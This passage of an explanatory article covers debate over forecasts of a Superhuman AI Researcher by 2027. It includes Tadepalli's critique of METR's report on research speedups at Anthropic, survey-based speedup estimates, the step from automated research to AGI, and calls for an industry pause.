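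### Tadepalli's change of mind

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely supported it. Two weeks later, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that people, including himself, were revising their forecasts too quickly.

He noticed that METR had ruled out only the computing power used for training. Anthropic might also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thought such an increase very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. He concluded that the extra compute for experiments was probably about as important as AI's help.

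His own figure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because if the causes multiply, a factor of 1.24 explains about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, not half. And if Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, part of that effect was also due to AI. But the objection still affects the forecast, because a company can't keep speeding up the growth of its experimental compute indefinitely, whereas the forecasts for 2027 assume that AI's contribution will keep growing.

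Tadepalli also doubted the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported, which came from informal polls where people answered with emoji. In his earlier explanation, he assumed that AI made researchers seven times as fast. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, as in the AI Futures Model, a sevenfold speedup is worth as much as 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. He suspected the researchers would reject that trade.

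OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the square-root rule, that is a speedup of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.6}} \approx 1.3$$

which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast in Greenblatt's model. This is a better question than asking for a multiple, since people have to think about what they would give up. But the comparison was with GPT-5.2, already a capable model, so the answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave. It also comes from another company. Tadepalli accepted that the true speedup was probably higher than 1.3, though not by much.

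The most important disagreement about the November evidence is whether AI speeds up researchers by a factor of 1.3 or by Cotra's factor of 10. If researchers are ten times as fast, AI is already doing most of what a Superhuman AI Researcher would do for a company. If they are 1.3 times as fast, something else must be the main cause of the acceleration. METR could narrow the gap by asking Anthropic's staff OpenAI's question, or by comparing teams with and without access to the newest models.

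Google DeepMind's recovery gave Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Many people, including him, had stopped counting the company among the leaders because they assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. Then Google released new Gemini models that did extremely well on benchmarks. If better AI assistance were decisive, a company with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive, but companies release models at different times, and Tadepalli acknowledged that Google's unreleased models might still be behind those of its rivals.

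### From automated research to AGI

Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, the date of AGI would remain uncertain. Tadepalli argued that METR's report is about AI's help with AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt that automating this research would quickly lead to AGI. They think AI will need data from other fields, which a company can't produce by doing AI research faster. Someone with that view can accept the whole report and still expect AGI to take many years. Lifland and colleagues assume a much shorter gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher and AGI, because the AI could work on the remaining skills itself.

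METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding is evidence against an early limit on automated research, although Anthropic removed the analysis behind the finding. It is only weak evidence about other fields.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) thought that nearly every AI safety discussion in San Francisco had come to revolve around whether AI would soon improve itself without limit. He doubted that this was the right argument to have. Ramez Naam had argued on Smith's site in September that no intelligence explosion was imminent.

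### A forecast that people want to prevent

Kokotajlo wrote on X that the new forecast left him afraid, sad and angry, according to 新智元. He and his co-authors called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. They also thought China could probably steal the method for training one.

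Their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that no such slowdown happens. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by about two months, which would move a July 2027 date only to September, even if nothing replaced the lost work. A pause across the industry would make the forecast impossible to score, because if 2027 then ended without a Superhuman AI Researcher, no one could tell whether the forecasters had been right about the technology.
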